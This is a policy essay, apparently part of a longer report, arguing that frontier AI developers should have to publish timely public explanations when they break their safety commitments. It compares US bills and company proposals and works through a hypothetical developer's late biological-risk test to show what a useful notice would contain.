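The duty would probably work best if developers had to issue a short public notice within days of discovering a breach and a full explanation within a month. Both would go to a regulator that has to reply in public and keep the case open until the breach has ended. Lawmakers could borrow much of the wording from existing laws and bills. The hardest parts to draft are who decides that a breach has happened and how to make staying silent worse for a developer than disclosing the breach.

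### Which promises count

A law could cover only a developer's safety framework, as SB 53 does, or every safety promise the company has made in public. The narrow version is easier to enforce, but a company can avoid the duty by putting its ambitious promises in another document. The broad version would require regulators to search blog posts and interviews, and executives would soon stop making specific promises in public.

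A public register is a reasonable compromise. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law, proposes that developers file their frameworks with a regulator, which would publish them in a catalogue. The register could also include promises to governments, such as those made at Seoul. Developers could still make promises elsewhere but would have to label them non-binding, so that customers could tell the difference.

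The duty needs a threshold for revisions, because a corrected typo doesn't need an explanation. SB 53 leaves each developer to decide which changes are "material". The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria. It would be simpler to require an explanation for any change that removes or loosens a test, threshold, safeguard or deadline. The developer should also publish its reasons in advance, perhaps 30 days before the change takes effect. Larkfield could then no longer drop its promise of an outside test the day before a release. The wait would cause some delay in fixing bad rules, so the regulator would need the power to shorten it.

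### Who decides that a breach has happened

A finding of breach by the developer, an auditor or a regulator should be enough to trigger the duty, because each has weaknesses. The developer can usually identify its own breach fastest, but it may prefer not to look. An auditor has access to internal records but may come only once a year. A regulator is more independent but needs expert staff.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on safety incidents has useful wording for breaches that a developer finds itself. The deadline runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not postpone it while its lawyers debated the matter.

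ARI proposes that two government teams supply the regulator's findings. One would test the models and could discover that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the developer had not responded. The other would examine the developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks, and could discover that the developer had never run a promised test. Whistleblower reports could prompt extra examinations.

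#### Disputed wording

When the meaning of a promise is in dispute, the law could let the developer publish its own interpretation, let the regulator decide, or stop the release until the dispute is settled. ARI prefers the third option and argues that development or deployment should halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This would give companies a strong reason to write clearly, but it could also delay a harmless product for weeks because of one badly drafted sentence.

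A ruling from the regulator seems better for most cases. A developer that is unsure could ask the regulator before release. If it releases the model anyway and the regulator later finds a breach, it would owe an explanation, in which it could dispute the finding. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and the regulator could treat frameworks the same way. Under that rule, OpenAI would have gained little by calling its own wording ambiguous on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

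### How long a developer should have

Existing proposals set deadlines ranging from three days to a month. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident. An earlier draft of the same rules allowed 15 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. ARI would require a filing within four business days when AI takes over materially more of a developer's own research. It modelled this rule on the reports that listed American companies file with the SEC after major events.

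With a short deadline, people learn about a breach while they can still react, but the developer may not yet know the cause. So the first notice, due after four business days, could be limited to the broken commitment, the known facts and any temporary safeguards. The cause and the remediation plan could follow by day 30.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which the company published in 2025 as a model for legislation, includes a "30-day right to cure". Such a right usually lets a company escape a penalty if it fixes the problem in time. That may be fair for fines, but the company should still have to explain the breach publicly. If Larkfield finished its promised test three weeks late, it would have cured the breach, but the public would have used an untested model for those three weeks.

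### What the notice should say

The law itself should list what the explanation must contain, rather than leave this to later regulations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill's incident reports need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Any further requirements depend on later regulations.

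A breach notice should quote the promise and state what happened, why, and what risk this created. It should also include which safeguards are in place meanwhile, when each fix will be ready and who approved the decision. Most of these items resemble the FRC's criteria for a good explanation. Those criteria don't include who approved the decision, but Anthropic and ARI both want each developer to name an officer responsible for its framework.

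A notice that says who approved a release, and whether anyone senior objected, makes uncomfortable facts harder to overlook. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures hid a habit of "strategic overlooking" of such facts. The paper calls for developers to document their trade-offs and the reasons for them. Junior staff should stay anonymous, or they may stop putting objections in writing.

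#### One breach, two notices

Suppose Larkfield released a model called Lark 3 on Monday 1 March, and the outside laboratory needed until 22 March to finish the promised tests. On 5 March, Larkfield might publish this:

> Safety is central to everything we do at Larkfield. As part of our iterative approach to deployment, some evaluation work on Lark 3 continued after its initial availability. We are confident that appropriate safeguards were in place throughout. We are working closely with our external partners to strengthen our processes.

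It would be hard to prove any of this false. Here is a useful explanation of the same breach:

> Our framework states that "an independent laboratory will finish testing each new model for biological-weapons risk before release." We broke this promise by releasing Lark 3 on 1 March, when the laboratory had finished 11 of its 30 tests. We had given the laboratory access twelve days late because we were still repairing a fault in the model. We could have postponed the release, but we had promised customers a launch on 1 March. Our chief executive approved the release on 26 February, although our head of safety had advised waiting. The remaining tests measure whether Lark 3 can help a novice rescue a failed laboratory procedure. Our own tests, which are easier, found no sign that it can, but we cannot rule it out. Since 4 March we have blocked requests for help with growing or modifying viruses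 and bacteria. The laboratory expects to finish on 22 March, and we will publish its findings on 24 March. If the laboratory finds that Lark 3 can give this help, or has not finished on time, we will withdraw the model within a day. From 15 April, our release software will block any launch without the laboratory's signed report.

| Required item | Boilerplate | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Missing | Quoted in full |
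| What happened | "Some evaluation work" continued | Release with 19 of 30 tests unfinished |
| Cause | Missing | Late access and a fixed launch date |
| Risk created | Missing | A specific ability that Larkfield cannot rule out |
| Interim safeguards | "Appropriate" | A block on specific requests since 4 March |
| Fixes | "Strengthen our processes" | Dates for the tests, the findings and the new release rule |
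| Who approved it | Missing | The chief executive, against advice |

The useful version is a little over three times as long and far more embarrassing, because in it Larkfield admits that it put a launch date ahead of a safety test. A form with seven boxes would make the company disclose some of this, but Larkfield could still give "operational reasons" as the cause, so someone needs the power to send the form back.

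### A regulator who has to reply

An attorney general is a poor choice to receive the explanation because prosecutors often can't comment on a possible case. A legislative committee can ask blunt questions but may lack the expertise to judge the answers. A specialist regulator is the best choice if it has staff and must publish its response.

The FRONTIER Act only partly provides this. The Under Secretary must review every incident report but does not have to answer it, and would publish only anonymous totals once a year. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill gives this official no budget, no fixed term and no power to demand documents about an incident.

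A better rule would give the regulator 30 days to state publicly whether it accepts the explanation and list the questions the developer has not answered. If the regulator missed its deadline, the notice would go to a legislative committee. This would put some pressure on a regulator that had become too friendly with the industry.

The regulator's powers should be set out in a statute. The same blog post compares two American bodies that investigate failures. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board by law, and it has investigated accidents under presidents of both parties for about 60 years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did similar work on hacking, was created only by executive order. The government dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation.

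#### Keeping the case open

The Bank of England's three-month interval between letters would be too long when the public is using an untested model. Larkfield should report on each date in its plan, and at least every 30 days, until the breach is over. Each update should begin with what Larkfield promised in the previous one and what happened.

Someone other than the developer should decide when a breach has been resolved. The FRONTIER Act would license private verification organisations to assess the largest developers at least every six months. Each organisation would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer took it. It would have a reason to follow up, because it could lose its licence if a developer's safeguards proved inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

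### What a developer may leave out

Some breaches involve secrets, such as a weakness in the security around model weights. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of a legislative proposal from OpenAI, Khan (2026) warns that the usual grounds for redaction are broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan wants developers to file a confidential full version with a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over what they remove from the public version.

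The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But a separate clause on compliance audits gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted report. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and a developer would prefer the second.

The law could forbid developers from redacting the promise, the date and the fact of the breach in a breach notice. Technical details could stay confidential until the developer has fixed the problem. Even without those details, attackers would sometimes learn from a notice that a weakness exists, so the regulator should be able to delay publication briefly in serious cases.

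### Making silence expensive

A developer that admits breaking a promise should face a smaller penalty than one that hides the breach. Suppose that Larkfield would lose 10 by admitting a breach, counting publicity and legal risk, and that outsiders would discover a hidden breach 20% of the time. If Larkfield hides the breach, it loses 10 plus a penalty for silence, *S*, if outsiders discover it, and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.2 × (10 + *S*), which equals 10 when *S* is 40. For Larkfield to lose less by admitting the breach, the penalty for silence must be more than four times the loss from admitting it.

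If audits raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over 10 would be enough. These numbers are invented, but in general the penalty for hiding a breach has to be more severe when the breach is harder to detect. Reducing the fine for self-reported breaches would also help.

Current proposals don't separate these penalties clearly. The FRONTIER Act sets one maximum of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a new violation, so Larkfield's 21 days could cost it up to $21 million whether or not it told anyone. The bill bans false statements only in the reports that accompany new models, so the ban apparently doesn't cover a false reason for weakening a framework. In 2025, Anthropic proposed a wider ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. ARI proposes protecting developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and never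 penalising anyone "for a truthful disclosure alone".

### Proposals for showing compliance

Several published proposals contain something close to a breach notice, but they differ in whether the developer vouches for itself or someone else checks.

Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, a developer would certify publicly that it complies with its framework and confirm, before releasing a model, that it has put the framework into practice. Larkfield could not honestly have signed that confirmation on 1 March, so it would have had to wait, lie or leave it unsigned. A missing certificate would at least alert people, though Larkfield would not have to explain why it was missing.

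ARI does not trust certificates and wants government examiners in every large developer from the start. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could help later, if a good market for them develops. Most of what developers disclose about automated research would stay confidential, and the blueprint would not require them to publish explanations of breaches.

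The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would require a yearly compliance audit, published with redactions. This audit is almost identical to the Illinois one and has the same weaknesses: it is slow, and the explanation comes from the auditor.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 contains a less obvious precedent. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. Developers could ignore the advice, but they would have to publish the findings and how they responded. This is in effect comply or explain, with a government body writing the recommendations. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that the proposal is weakest for the worst risks, because disclosure does not stop a release that the evaluator has warned against.

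| Proposal | Who vouches for compliance | What the public would learn about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The developer | Perhaps only that a certificate is missing |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | An annual auditor, with CAISI testing models | How the developer responded to CAISI's findings |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An annual auditor; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The auditor's account of material deviations |
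| ARI, 2026 | Government examiners | No breach notice specified |

Other proposals focus more on dangers than on broken commitments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. A House proposal from June 2026 would require companies to disclose thefts of model weights and threats to public safety, according to PYMNTS. Neither would clearly cover Larkfield's late test.

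#### Who is for and against

The best guide to who would support a duty to explain is who has supported or opposed similar rules. When California's legislature considered SB 53 in 2025, supporters included TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. Requiring outside checks is more controversial than requiring publication. CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to such checks in New York, where legislators eventually removed them.

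The large developers have become more willing to accept outside checks. OpenAI's blueprint supports annual compliance audits. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory independent tests and for government power to block dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). Its support looked less firm in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

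Six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). ARI welcomed it as an improvement on the earlier draft but asked for critical changes. ARI would probably consider a duty to explain too weak by itself, since its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their own commitments, and that developers alone should not set the standards.

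### Fines, audits and pre-release approval

A duty to explain works best alongside fines and audits. Without them, a company could stay silent or miss its own breaches.

Pre-release approval is more of a substitute for the duty. If Larkfield needed a licence to release Lark 3, the regulator could ask for the laboratory's report and withhold the licence until it arrived, so there would be no breach to explain. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

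Unlike a duty to explain, approval also addresses the risk that a developer whose promises are weak will keep them all and still release a dangerous model. But many promises concern what happens after a release or entirely inside the company, such as guarding model weights or monitoring AI agents as they work. A licence granted in March is little evidence that the developer still keeps those promises in September.

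The strongest practical argument for a duty to explain is that it could take effect quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods yet for measuring some of the worst risks, but a regulator doesn't need them to ask why a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. Khan considers transparency rules the quickest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice, because templates already exist.

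Explanations could also help officials use stronger powers. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Larkfield's admission that it could not rule out a dangerous ability would show officials which ability to investigate, though it would not prove such a risk.

### How much work would it be?

The duty would cover few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, and estimates for California's law go up to eight. Anthropic reported four lapses in its first compliance review, and METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards. If eight developers each had four breaches and five revisions a year, they would publish 72 explanations in total.

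Suppose an average explanation takes 100 hours of staff time at $200 an hour. Each developer would then need 900 hours a year, at a cost of $180,000, or 0.04% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. These are rough guesses, which tend to be low. One company's first assessment of its financial controls took 12 times as long as the SEC had predicted. Even at 12 times the estimate, the duty would require about six full-time staff and cost around $2.2 million a year, or 0.4% of the same company's revenue.

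The regulator's work would also be manageable. Reading and answering 72 explanations at 40 hours each would occupy fewer than two people. Follow-up and disputes might raise that to ten people, who would cost perhaps $3 million a year. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

Finding the breaches would be the larger expense. Anthropic's search of hundreds of millions of transcripts shows how large that job can be. A developer that already checks its own compliance would pay little extra, while one that has never checked would have to build a system to do it.
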